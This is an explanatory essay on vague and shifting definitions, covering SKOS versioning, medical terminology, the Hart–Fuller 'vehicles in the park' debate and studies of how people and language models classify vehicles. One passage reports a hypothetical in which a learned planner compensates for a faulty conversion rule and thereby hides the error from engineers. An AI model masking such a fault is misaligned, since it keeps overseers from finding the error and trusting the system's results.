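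In December the group went back to the 2004 namespace and kept the name "broader" for the term with the changed meaning. In resolving a second objection, the group admitted that the change might affect published vocabularies and that users would need to know about it (W3C, *Last Call Comment*, 2008). Miles and Bechhofer put the warning in an appendix to *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009). The same appendix lists nine terms that the group had removed, but does not formally state that they were deprecated. The 2005 draft had said that users could expect a deprecated term to remain unchanged indefinitely and to come with instructions on what to use instead. But that policy covered only the working group of the time, whose charter had since expired.

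### Who was already using the new meaning?

DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, shows that people were departing from the old definition before W3C changed it. In October 2008, Vatant (2008) searched it for churches in Paris and got only the two in direct subcategories. He noticed that DBpedia used the 2004 identifier, which was defined as transitive, but behaved as if the 2008 definition applied. Richard Cyganiak explained that Wikipedia's categories are more like tags than a proper hierarchy. Applying transitivity to them would make Berlin a subcategory of Mexico, Asia and Jesus.

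The change therefore brought the definition into line with DBpedia's use, without anyone editing DBpedia's data, and took inferences away from the Library of Congress. Even the library's headings didn't clearly suit a transitive definition. Summers (2007) had been surprised to learn how flawed their hierarchy was, and supposed that declaring it transitive would just make the flaws explicit. Spero objected, in a message that Reinhardt (2009) quotes, that without transitive links, standard indexing practices such as giving a document only its most specific headings no longer worked as before.

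Idehen, of the database company OpenLink, described a query option that let users follow "broader" links up the whole chain, even though the term was no longer transitive. Two people could then send nearly the same query, with the same identifier, to the same database and get different results.

The older definition was also sometimes hard to find. W3C keeps dated copies of SKOS, listed in its *Version History* (2004). But a user in an exchange with Idehen complained that the address containing the 2004 date returned the newest revision, and that many databases had stored that revision under the old address.

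Booth took a relaxed view of the outcome in 2009. He wrote that changing definitions under fixed identifiers could be disastrous for some applications but might be the cheapest choice for others, and that it was acceptable if the maintainers had set expectations properly. W3C had a reasonable defence on this point, since it had labelled "broader" as "testing" in 2005. But a warning in the specification doesn't help people who use a program its author no longer maintains.

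### Permanent codes in medicine

The SKOS group had no settled rule. In April 2008 a member asked what guidance W3C could give designers choosing between a new namespace and a modified one. W3C's *Deprecating Terms or Modifying Terms* (2008) lists the question as raised but not closed. Uschold (2008) complained in October that there was still no accepted practice. The makers of WordNet, a large dictionary database, had just given every entry in a new version a new identifier, although many entries meant the same as before.

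Uschold, quoted in Ruttenberg's (2008) reply, proposed that a term should get a new identifier if its meaning changes and keep the old one if it doesn't. If "broader" kept its identifier after its meaning changed, a program that had loaded data under both meanings could not determine which links to chain. If every term got a new identifier, the program would treat an unchanged concept as two different ones.

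Ruttenberg thought it was tricky to decide what counts as different semantics, since strictly any new axiom changes a term's semantics. He preferred to ask whether the authors still intended the term to denote the same things. He argued that most revisions only describe those things better, so the identifier should stay the same.

This is a sensible rule for "liver", where everyone can point to the organ they're trying to describe. It is harder to apply to ex:Vehicle. Suppose the parks department adds an axiom that every vehicle has an engine. The department might say it had always meant this. But A and B have both been banning bicycles under the old text, so their decisions make it look as if the term has changed.

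Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because doctors may need to interpret patient records that are decades old. In 1998 James Cimino, who worked on medical terminologies, set out a rule he called concept permanence. Once a concept exists, its meaning must never change, although editors may give it a better name or retire it from new use. His example was non-A, non-B hepatitis, a diagnosis from before doctors could test for hepatitis C. Editors can't rename the code "hepatitis C", because some patients with the old diagnosis may have had something else. They can't delete it either, because old records contain it.

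The editors of SNOMED CT, an international terminology for health records, and of the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, follow this practice. They mark a retired code as inactive or obsolete and leave it in place, often with a pointer to a possible replacement. Ruttenberg described a similar policy for the Open Biomedical Ontologies, a family of shared ontologies. Some of them changed daily, so issuing new identifiers with each release was impractical.

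These ontologies were also switching all their identifiers to numbers. Ruttenberg argued that if SKOS had used numbers, W3C could have just relabeled the old term "broader transitive". He was probably right that the word "broader" in the address caused much of the trouble, since everyone wanted it for their own preferred meaning.

Concept permanence binds the editors of a terminology but not its users. When a more sensitive test becomes available, doctors may begin to give an old code to milder cases. The code would then cover a different group of patients, even if the editors had followed the rule.

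### A rate that is wrong by a factor of eight

*Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2026) describes an invented case in which one company changes a definition and its partner doesn't find out. A supplier and an assembler each run a digital twin, a software model of a plant, updated with live data. The supplier publishes its "capacity" in units per eight-hour shift. The assembler plans in units per hour, so an engineer writes a rule that divides the supplier's figure by eight.

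Months later, the supplier moves to twelve-hour shifts and redefines "capacity" as units per hour. Suppose it can make 80 units an hour. It used to send 640, which the assembler correctly converted to 80. Now it sends 80, which the assembler converts to 10. The message has the right format and the number is plausible, so the software accepts it.

Sekar and Nezamoddini argue that a planner trained by trial and error could hide the mistake. When its plans fell short, it would adjust its own behaviour to compensate, because its training can change nothing else. The faulty conversion rule would stay in place. An engineer looking at a chart would see the sudden drop from 80 to 10, but might reasonably take it for a real shortage.

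Nobody has tested whether learned planners do this. Sekar and Nezamoddini screened 5,833 records and found 32 studies of connected twins that met their criteria. None combined a learner with an explicit mapping between companies' terms, and in all 32 the developers fixed the mapping before the system began to run. Some researchers had detected and repaired changes of meaning within a single company, but nobody had done so between companies while their twins were running.

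Versioning could have prevented the mistake in the factory. When the supplier edited a definition, it could have attached a new version number to its messages, and the assembler's software could have rejected any version its engineers hadn't checked. The same precaution would help AI agents that load different versions of an ontology. It works because the change is made to a text, and software can compare texts.

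Klein and colleagues accept that a concept could in theory change without any change in its specification, but say this usually means that somebody modelled it badly. With learned systems, it could happen to a well-modelled term. Suppose an update from B's developer makes B start counting e-scooters as vehicles. The ontology's version number stays the same, and comparing the file with last year's copy shows no difference. At the original mix of arrivals, B's disagreement rate with A falls from 1% to 0.4%. The park's staff would probably welcome that if they knew about it, but the next update could raise the rate, and the ontology's records wouldn't show that either.

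## Why does a definition leave some cases undecided?

Agents A and B cannot tell from the entry for ex:Vehicle whether an e-scooter is a vehicle. A longer entry would settle that case, but philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether any entry could be long enough to settle every case.

### Pitching, large dogs and a robot that barks

A park sign that reads "No pitching" is ambiguous because "pitching" could mean putting up tents or throwing baseballs. The doubt disappears once the parks department explains which it meant. Ontologies handle ambiguity well because each meaning can have its own identifier.

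The rule "No large dogs" is vague. A Great Dane is large and a terrier isn't, but a warden could measure a spaniel to the millimetre and still not know whether it counts as large. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the similar example of a man 180 cm tall, about whom people's judgements conflict. The usual solution is to set a numerical cut-off. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, offer 1.835 metres as a possible cut-off for "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such stipulations change the topic instead of answering the original question. That objection doesn't matter for a parks department, which needs only a workable rule about dogs.

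"No dogs" looks safer than either. Everyone at the gate might agree for a century about which animals are dogs, until a visitor brings a four-legged robot that barks, fetches sticks and chases the ducks. The people who put up the sign hadn't decided anything about robots, so they can't settle the question by remembering what they meant. This kind of gap is called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts quote a real example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" caused little trouble until technology let one woman supply the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it.

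Fine's *Vagueness Truth Logic* makes roughly the same distinction between terms that have borderline cases and terms that could have them. If every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it still could have some.

### Waismann's argument

The term "open texture" comes from a 1945 paper by Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had belonged to the Vienna Circle. Members of that group had tied the meaning of a statement to the way one would verify it. Waismann wanted to show that nobody can conclusively verify even a statement like "there is a cat next door". His argument, which Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, reconstructs, has four steps:

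1. People define a term by setting it apart from the alternatives they have thought of. They define gold, for example, in contrast to other metals and alloys.
2. No description of a real thing is ever complete, because someone could always add another detail.
3. So nobody can list in advance every combination of features that might turn up.
4. So something might turn up that meets the definition but has an unforeseen feature, which makes people doubt whether the term applies.

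Waismann imagined a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new type of radiation, and a cat that grew to a gigantic size. He admitted that such things don't happen, but it was enough for his purpose that they could.

He exempted mathematics. A definition of the natural numbers that starts from zero and keeps adding one leaves nothing out. The meaning of "even number" is also clear, and nobody can check a claim about all even numbers one at a time only because there are infinitely many of them.

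The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose chemists define gold as the element with atomic number 79. The radiating metal either has that number or doesn't, whatever else we might discover about it. If it does, it is gold by that definition, and any remaining doubt is about whether to keep the definition. Waismann partly concedes this when he writes that definitions of such terms can always be corrected. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what we can know, and for seeming to think that only definitions can draw boundaries.

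Putnam's view of "water" suggests another objection, that science will eventually settle the odd cases of "gold" too. Shapiro and Roberts don't reject this, but they point out that people also have purposes other than scientific ones. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, although a biologist groups them with oranges.

A definition can go wrong by giving no answer about a new case, or by giving an answer that people don't want to accept. The difference matters more for rules than for chemistry, because whoever applies a rule could accept the unwelcome answer.

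### Hart's core and Fuller's truck

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) responded to the American legal realists, who he thought had understated how much rules determine what judges decide. He argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't communicate at all. An automobile is in the core of "vehicle". Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, where he put bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes.

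Logic can't settle cases in the penumbra. If airplanes are vehicles, it follows that nobody may bring one into the park, but no logical rule determines whether airplanes are vehicles. A judge has to choose, and Hart thought the judge could still choose reasonably, in light of the rule's purpose.

He took up Waismann's term three years later in *The Concept of Law*, in a chapter called *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. There he explained the penumbra by two human limitations. Lawmakers don't know everything that will happen, and as a result they haven't fully decided what they want. When they ban cars from a park, they decide that quiet is worth more than the convenience of motorists. They haven't decided whether it is worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they haven't thought about electric toy cars. Studying the word "vehicle" can't settle that case, because it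 requires a decision about noise and children.

Scholars disagree about whether Hart's notion of open texture is still Waismann's. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* (2020) treats it as a milder version, with everyday examples in place of bizarre ones. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023) argues that Hart and Waismann were writing about different things. Brian Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument for giving judges some discretion, rather than a claim about the nature of language.

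A careful drafter could have dealt with Hart's cases in advance, since airplanes and roller skates were familiar in 1958 and one more sentence would have settled them. But nobody could have written that sentence about a thing they had never imagined. A case that drafters could not foresee can later become one they can settle. Someone writing park rules in 1958 could hardly have mentioned rented e-scooters, but someone writing them now can.

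In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle even the core cases. His example is a military truck in perfect working order, used as a war memorial. It ought to be as clear a case as any car, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Cars seem easy, he explained, because a noisy car must stay out whether the rule is there to protect quiet or people on foot. We see this so quickly that we don't notice we have thought about the rule's purpose.

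Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hadn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law.

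Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the station is the better example, because the passenger was asleep as a matter of physiology, whereas one can at least argue that a truck on a pedestal has stopped being a vehicle. He imagines a range of cases, from a working truck without its keys to a tank whose parts have been welded in place. A and B might therefore need to inspect the welding on their tank to decide whether it is still a vehicle.

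Schauer's main argument is that Fuller's own examples depend on literal meaning. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought of the rule. Schauer adds that if words had meaning only in a particular context, we couldn't understand sentences we had never seen. He is an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency, but he can understand more of a New Zealand statute on it than of a French statute on free expression, a subject he knows well.

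He then separates failures of language from failures of law. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that met every criterion for being a goldfinch and then exploded. If a statute protected goldfinches, judges wouldn't know whether to call the creature a goldfinch, so they wouldn't know how to apply the statute. More often the words are clear and the result is terrible. In 1889 a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had killed. The majority and dissenting judges agreed that the inheritance statute, read literally, gave him the property, but they disagreed about whether to follow it.

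On this account, whether officials should depart from clear words to avoid a bad result is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much one trusts those officials. Schauer thinks a legal system may reasonably accept some bad results to stop judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think they know better.

Schauer seems right that words bring some meaning of their own to the park rule, but Fuller's point about how people read still holds. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus on Hart's side but argues that readers rely on a rule's purpose without noticing, so many doubts never arise. Tamanaha also thinks a bicycle is plainly a vehicle and wonders why Hart put it in the penumbra. People who accept a core can still disagree about where it ends, and later surveys found ordinary people divided over objects like bicycles.

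### Do rules for interpreting rules help?

Under one of the canons, the standard guides lawyers use to interpret laws, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same type as those listed. A case that Schauer believes gave Hart the idea for his example of a rule against vehicles in a park shows how far this canon helps. A 1919 federal law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line. Its definition of a motor vehicle listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, then added any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails. McBoyle had a stolen airplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma.

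The canon requires a judge to look for similarity but doesn't specify which similarities count. Airplanes and automobiles both have engines and carry people, but only airplanes fly, so the canon doesn't settle whether they are the same type of thing. Hart argued that canons are themselves general rules that need interpretation, so they can reduce the uncertainty but can't eliminate it.

If every guide to applying a rule needs another guide, the process may never end. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose insights Hart drew on according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, worried about this even in arithmetic. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When told to go on as before, he answers that he is. Perhaps he understood the instruction as "add two up to 1,000 and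 four after that", which fits every example he had seen.

Kripke turned this into a sharper problem in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The answer under quus is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus, so her past answers don't show which one she meant. Recalling a definition of addition in terms of counting doesn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

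The sceptic goes much further than Waismann, who did not doubt that "gold" applies to ordinary gold. If the sceptic is right, nothing makes it true that what A meant by "vehicle" includes the next ordinary car to arrive.

One reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions show what they will answer rather than what they should. Lewis's reply is that addition is a more natural operation than quus, which is convincing but again helps little with the e-scooter.

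Kripke's answer, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that no further fact about the individual settles what she meant. Instead, members of her community compare her answers with their own and accept that she means plus if the answers generally agree. Critics object that this makes it hard to see how a whole community could be wrong. Others, including John McDowell, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, think the puzzle wrongly assumes that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. They take Wittgenstein to have held that people can grasp a rule through training and practice, without interpreting it.

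The last two replies both rely on shared practice, and so does Hart. For him, plain cases are just the familiar ones, where people generally agree in their judgements. But two groups can each have a firm practice and still apply the same text differently. Schauer notes that baseball umpires in the American and National Leagues used to call different pitches strikes under the same written rules. Nobody thought this difference allowed an American League umpire to use the National League's strike zone.

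For a learned system, training takes the place of upbringing. A network trained only on sums of small numbers may well give strange answers for larger ones, so the quus problem arises in engineering as well as in philosophy. Two systems trained separately may also resemble the two leagues, each consistent in its own way. The philosophical arguments can't determine how often that happens.

### What a closed list costs

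At most, Waismann's argument shows that no definition of an ordinary thing is guaranteed to be complete. It doesn't follow that definitions are useless or that a rule must leave cases open. Suppose the parks department lists vehicles instead of describing them. It bans cars, buses, ambulances and bicycles, and allows everything else. A and B now agree about all ten objects, so their disagreement rate is zero.

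But some of these decisions are bad. An ambulance has to stop at the gate even when someone in the park is having a heart attack, while a bulldozer is allowed in. Suppose that the department, if asked, would also have kept out e-scooters, delivery robots and the tank. With the original mix of arrivals, the list lets in ten unwanted things per thousand. After the rental company opens, that rises to just over 200. The disagreement rate is still zero, so an inspector who looked only at disagreement would find nothing wrong.

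The department could reverse the default and ban every wheeled object it hasn't listed. A new design of wheelchair would then be banned until somebody added it to the list. Which default is better depends on whether it is worse to let in something dangerous or to keep out something harmless. People who write rules for AI systems, including those who put law into formal code, face the same choice. OWL has no such default, so they can't leave the choice to a reasoner.

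A strict definition works much like a list. Hart considered a judge who decides that a vehicle is anything that is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and who applies these three conditions everywhere. The judge must then ban the child's electric car and allow bicycles. Hart thought decisions this blind hardly counted as decisions, and that one might as well toss a coin. This seems too harsh, because people can read the three conditions and leave the electric car at home, but they can't plan around a coin toss.

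In 1961, Hart took a more favourable view of fixing the answer in advance and described where it works well. It works for laws against killing because, although the circumstances vary enormously, very few of them change our view of the act, and lawmakers can list most of the exceptions, such as self-defence. It also works for deciding which side of the road to drive on, where the choice hardly matters as long as everyone follows the same rule. Where circumstances vary in ways that matter, legislatures tend to set a loose standard, such as a "fair rate" or "safe system" of work, and let an agency that knows the industry fill in the details. Courts do something similar with "reasonable care".

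The names of Chethan's factory stations are arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Calling the bonding station "S4" or "BOND-1" makes no important difference, so a closed list of names has almost no drawback. "Minimize harm" is more like the legal standard of reasonable care. A developer could replace it with a list of forbidden outputs, but would then be deciding in advance how to handle requests that nobody had thought of yet.

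Even a closed list leaves some open texture, because the default covers only what isn't on the list, and somebody has to decide what is on it. For example, they may have to decide whether an old car is still a car after a gardener has filled it with soil and planted geraniums in it. Such questions are rarer if the rule says "Only the following models of car", and rarer still if it lists registration numbers, because a guard then only has to compare number plates. A forged plate could still cause trouble, but the remaining doubt is tiny. To achieve this, the department has given up any general rule about vehicles.

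Stipulated terms fall between lists and ordinary words in precision. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of replacing "home" in law with "domicile" and instructing readers to look it up in the statutes. Such terms can be precise enough for their purpose, though nobody can be certain that no doubt remains. Schauer adds that technical words like "bailment" can have a plain meaning for lawyers and almost none for anyone else. Their clarity depends on legal training as well as on the definition, so it could be lost between two groups with different training.

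### Settling a case by decision

The Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that McBoyle's airplane wasn't a vehicle under the 1919 law. Justice Holmes reasoned that the word would make most people think of things that move on land. In 1945, Congress amended the law to cover aircraft, though nobody had discovered that airplanes had been vehicles all along. The ruling and the amendment were both decisions, and each made clear whether the law covered airplanes.

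Hart compares a court to the official scorer in a game. Without a scorer, the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Once there is a scorer, only the scorer's ruling counts. That ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the scorer ignored the rule often enough, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A court's final authority is therefore compatible with a core of settled cases, and in the penumbra, where the rule leaves cases undecided, it lets people proceed.

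Some people think judges discover the answer in such cases instead of deciding it. On this view, the purposes behind a rule can be treated as part of the law, so a judge who consults them only finds what was already there. Hart thought this view couldn't strictly be refuted but was unnecessary, since one can simply acknowledge that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them with social aims in mind. He also feared that describing judges as discovering answers would make every question look as open as the hard ones. The dispute makes little difference at the park gate, because even if the rule's purpose contains an answer about e-scooters, A and B have drawn different answers from it and need an announcement to agree.

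That announcement also has to guide later cases. Suppose a court rules that an e-scooter is a vehicle, and the next visitor arrives on an electric unicycle. A precedent is an example, and Hart illustrates how hard it is to learn from examples by describing a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The boy has to work out whether he must also use the same hand or put his hat under the seat. A later court can narrow a precedent by finding a relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Hart nevertheless thought that English precedents had produced a vast number of rules as definite as any statute, because judges usually agree about which differences matter.

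Lawmakers can amend the text when they dislike the results of the precedents. Ordinary speakers adapt less formally. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers may settle a new case one way or the other, let the old word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A parks department could take the last approach by creating an identifier for small electric vehicles and writing a separate rule for them.

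All these remedies work only if somebody notices the case. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn warned that the disputes that reach court are as unrepresentative of all disputes as sleeping sickness is of normal life. An e-scooter rider whom A turns away may complain that B let a friend in, and the department can then make one ruling for both gates. If A and B both let in something the department would have banned, the person who brought it has no reason to ask for a ruling.

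## Do people and language models apply "vehicle" to the same things?

Hart put the automobile in the core of "vehicle" and the bicycle in the penumbra without surveying anyone. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked judges, law students and members of the public questions like "Is a canoe a vehicle?" to test whether the tools judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning, such as dictionaries, lead to the answers that ordinary people give. His results also show how far people agree on what a word applies to.

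### Trucks, bicycles and canoes

Tobia's longest list of vehicles and near-vehicles had 25 objects. He showed it to 96 American judges, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 201 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About a third of the participants answered with no definition and no rule to go on. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, later printed the percentages for the online participants, which include these:

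| Object | Share who called it a vehicle |
|---|---|
| Truck | 97% |
| Car | 95% |
| Ambulance | 93% |
| Helicopter | 78% |
| Airplane | 74% |
| Bicycle | 67% |
| Non-working truck displayed as a war memorial | 66% |
| Electric wheelchair | 51% |
| Canoe | 45% |
| Skateboard | 32% |
| Toy car | 30% |
| Baby stroller | 26% |
| Crutches | 5% |

Engel and McAdams attribute these figures to 2,835 people, but that many people took part in a later experiment, which covered ten words. Before rounding, every percentage is a multiple of 1/73, so about 73 people probably gave these answers. A figure near 50% could therefore be off by about 11 points either way.

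Hart was right that the word has a core. Hardly anyone denied that a truck is a vehicle, and some of those who did were probably careless, since 7% denied that "a vehicle" is a vehicle. But the same people split almost evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, which carelessness can't explain. A third of them also said that a bicycle is not a vehicle, though Tamanaha thought it plainly was.

Two-thirds of Tobia's participants called the memorial truck a vehicle. This doesn't refute Fuller, because he asked whether a park rule should keep such a truck out, and the participants weren't thinking about a park.

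If a share p of people call an object a vehicle, two people drawn at random disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 44% for the bicycle. The average over all 25 objects is about 28%, so two people would disagree about roughly seven of them. This is close to the 30% for agents A and B, and both rates would be much lower for ordinary traffic.

Legal training made little difference, and Tobia found the answers of judges, students and the public strikingly similar. Every judge who answered without a definition called the bus, the truck and the ambulance vehicles, but the judges split about evenly on the canoe, as did the other two groups. The similarity was between group averages, so two judges were about as likely to disagree about the canoe as two members of the public.

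### What is an "ailac"?

The other participants had to decide whether each object was an "ailac". Tobia replaced "vehicle" with this invented word so that they would rely on the information he gave them. Some read a dictionary definition: "a means of carrying or transporting something", or "an agent of transmission: carrier". Others got data on how news articles use "vehicle". They saw about fifty words that often appear near it, including "electric", "motor" and "parking", and nine snippets, one about a driver who lost control of an ailac on a wet road. Supporters of legal corpus linguistics, which looks for a word's meaning in large collections of text, recommend this type of evidence to courts.

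The judges' verdicts differed greatly depending on whether they read the dictionary definition or the usage data. Nearly all of those with the dictionary definition counted canoes, bicycles and airplanes as ailacs, and almost none of those with the usage data did. About 83% of judges with neither called a horse-drawn carriage a vehicle, compared with only 25% of those with the usage data. Even the bus fell from 100% to 68% with the usage data. The dictionary definition instead led judges to include too much. Of the judges who had it, 32% included crutches, compared with 8% of those without it, and most included a baby carrier worn on the shoulder.

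Tobia suspected that the usage data described typical vehicles, while the dictionary covered everything that counts as one. He asked another 82 people to rate how far each of ten objects was a "prototypical" vehicle and how far it was "technically" a vehicle. The verdicts based on usage data correlated closely with the first rating (0.93), and those based on the dictionary with the second (0.95). His explanation makes sense, because journalists rarely call a carriage a vehicle, although they'd agree that it is one.

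The experiment with 2,835 people included a comparison of two versions of a dictionary definition. This may be fairer than comparing a definition with a list of neighbouring words, since such a list is an odd way to learn what a word means. The comparison used ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "labor", with 25 objects for each. Some participants read Merriam-Webster's first definition in full, and others read it without its examples. For "vehicle", both versions define it as a means of carrying or transporting something, but only the full one mentions planes, trains, motor vehicles and mechanized equipment. Across the ten words, the odds of a "yes" were about 55% higher with the shorter version.

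This should worry anyone who writes the explanatory notes in an ontology. Adding a few examples to help explain ex:Vehicle might lead agents who read them to count fewer things as vehicles.

The effect of a definition is probably smaller in practice than in these experiments. Someone who reads the entry for ex:Vehicle also knows the English word, so they are unlikely to conclude that crutches are vehicles. But they are then relying partly on their knowledge of the word, not just on the entry.

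### The case against the survey

Tobia calculated that someone who relied only on the dictionary or the usage data would typically be wrong 20 to 35% of the time. The error rate depends on how many people he required to call an object a vehicle before it counted as one. For judges using the dictionary, the rate was 30% when half was enough and 51% when it took nine in ten.

In *The Corpus and the Critics*, Lee and Mouritsen (2021) dispute that these were errors. They are leading advocates of corpus methods, and Tobia took his test case from their work. They argue that answering a survey is an unnatural use of language, and that people's reports about words often don't match how they use them. When a survey conflicts with a large body of ordinary writing, they see no reason to assume the survey is right.

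They also fault the question Tobia asked. He didn't tell participants whether to count everything that could possibly be called a vehicle or only typical vehicles. He didn't mention a rule, although people might draw the line differently for a registration law, an insurance policy and a park rule. He also used a broad definition, although Lee and Mouritsen had listed several, including a narrower one that referred to an automobile.

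The first objection seriously weakens the error rates, which are valid only if the survey answers are correct. It matters much less for the finding that people disagree, which only requires comparing their answers with each other. The complaint about the broad definition supports the other main finding. If a narrower definition from an equally good source would have counted fewer things as vehicles, then the choice of definition matters.

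The missing standard may well explain why people split over the canoe. Some could have been asking whether it technically counts as a vehicle, and others whether it is a typical one. Neither a park sign nor the entry for ex:Vehicle specifies which question to ask.

The missing context is a more serious problem. Some of the people who called the memorial truck a vehicle would surely have let it into the park. Knowing a rule's purpose could lead people to agree more, or it could give them something new to disagree about, and we can't tell which from Tobia's data.

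### Turkeys at large

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, gave people rules to apply. He took 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text, and reduced each to a short provision and a question. One provision, from a Virginia case, makes it unlawful to let "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run at large on enclosed lands, and participants had to decide whether this covers a turkey. Each of the 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers answered eight such questions.

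On average, 74.7% of the non-lawyers and 77.3% of the lawyers chose the more popular answer. The more popular of two answers always gets at least half the votes, so three-quarters is about midway between an even split and unanimity. If a group splits three to one, two people picked at random will disagree 37.5% of the time.

Lawyers and non-lawyers had the same majority answer in 146 of the 180 disputes. The courts had sided with the non-lawyer majority in 139 and with the lawyer majority in 143. Martínez concludes that judges who appeal to plain meaning are mostly sincere about looking for it. The data support this conclusion and count against the view that legal language is hopelessly indeterminate. But a substantial minority usually read the same sentence the other way.

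All of these questions came from disputes that reached a court, and agreement on everyday cases must be higher. Martínez considered one everyday case easy enough to use as an attention check. He asked participants whether a rule that no vehicles are allowed in the park allows large vehicles, and excluded anyone who didn't answer "no" with at least 90% certainty.

People were also poor judges of whether others agreed with them. Non-lawyers were on average 86.5% sure of their own answers. Even when a clear majority agreed, they correctly predicted whether most other non-lawyers shared their reading only two-thirds of the time. Lawyers did worse at predicting non-lawyers (56%), despite a cash prize for the best predictions.

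People also tend to overlook differences in how they understand everyday nouns. In 2023, Louis Marti and colleagues asked people to judge how similar various animals and politicians were, and estimated from the answers that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of the concept for a typical noun. They also found that people strongly tended to assume others shared their version. People with different concepts may still apply a word to the same things, as when two people disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal but call all the same birds penguins. But the false assumption of agreement helps to explain why two park wardens might never think to compare their decisions.

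### A hundred answers from GPT-3.5

Judges have started to ask language models what words mean. In a 2024 case about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping", Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion suggesting that models could help. Engel and McAdams had already drafted one of the first systematic tests, using Tobia's 25 objects and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old.

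They asked the model about each object 100 times, at a setting where it gives each answer in proportion to the probability it assigns to that answer. They hoped the share of "yes" answers would resemble the share among people, and they preferred GPT-3.5 to the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared GPT-4's answers would hide minority views. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objected that the probability that a model says "yes" doesn't directly measure how people understand a word.

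Engel and McAdams tried four ways of asking:

- **"Is the following a vehicle?"** The model said "yes" every time for 11 objects and "no" every time for three. It also nearly always called the wheelchair, the toy car and the drone vehicles.
- **Define "vehicle" first, then classify the object.** The answers became more extreme, with 12 objects now getting 100 "yes" answers.
- **Estimate the percentage of people who said "yes".** Almost every average came out near the middle of the scale.
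- **Make the same estimate in words, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all".** The averages were now much closer to Tobia's, although still too high for toy cars, drones and roller skates.

The second attempt is relevant to ontologies because it made the model state a definition before deciding. The definitions varied. One required a machine, another only a movable object, and a third said that vehicles typically have wheels. Stating a definition first didn't bring the model's answers closer to people's.

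The fourth attempt's success is less impressive than it looks. Engel and McAdams arrived at it after three failures on the same 25 objects, so it may not work as well on others. They also judged success with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which found no significant difference (p = 0.28) but compares only the overall spread of two sets of numbers, ignoring which number belongs to which object. If the model had given trucks its figure for crutches and crutches its figure for trucks, the result would have been the same.

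They also used the fourth method to test the effect of context, which Lee and Mouritsen had said Tobia's survey lacked. Naming the rule that contained the word "vehicle" changed the estimates somewhat, but the object mattered more. Cars, trucks and airplanes rated highly under all five rules. The bicycle's average rating ranged from 70% for a drink-driving law to 82% for a law that increases the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle. These are GPT-3.5's estimates, and people might react to context more strongly.

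### Nine ways to ask about insurance

*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model gives the same verdict when someone rephrases the question. It used 138 invented insurance claims that an earlier team had asked people about. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's accessories, and the driver's GPS device breaks in an accident. The model had to decide whether the policy covered the device, based on how ordinary speakers understand "accessory".

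The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some changes were tiny, such as offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Other versions asked whether the driver was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered. In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 claims, the model gave both verdicts at least once.

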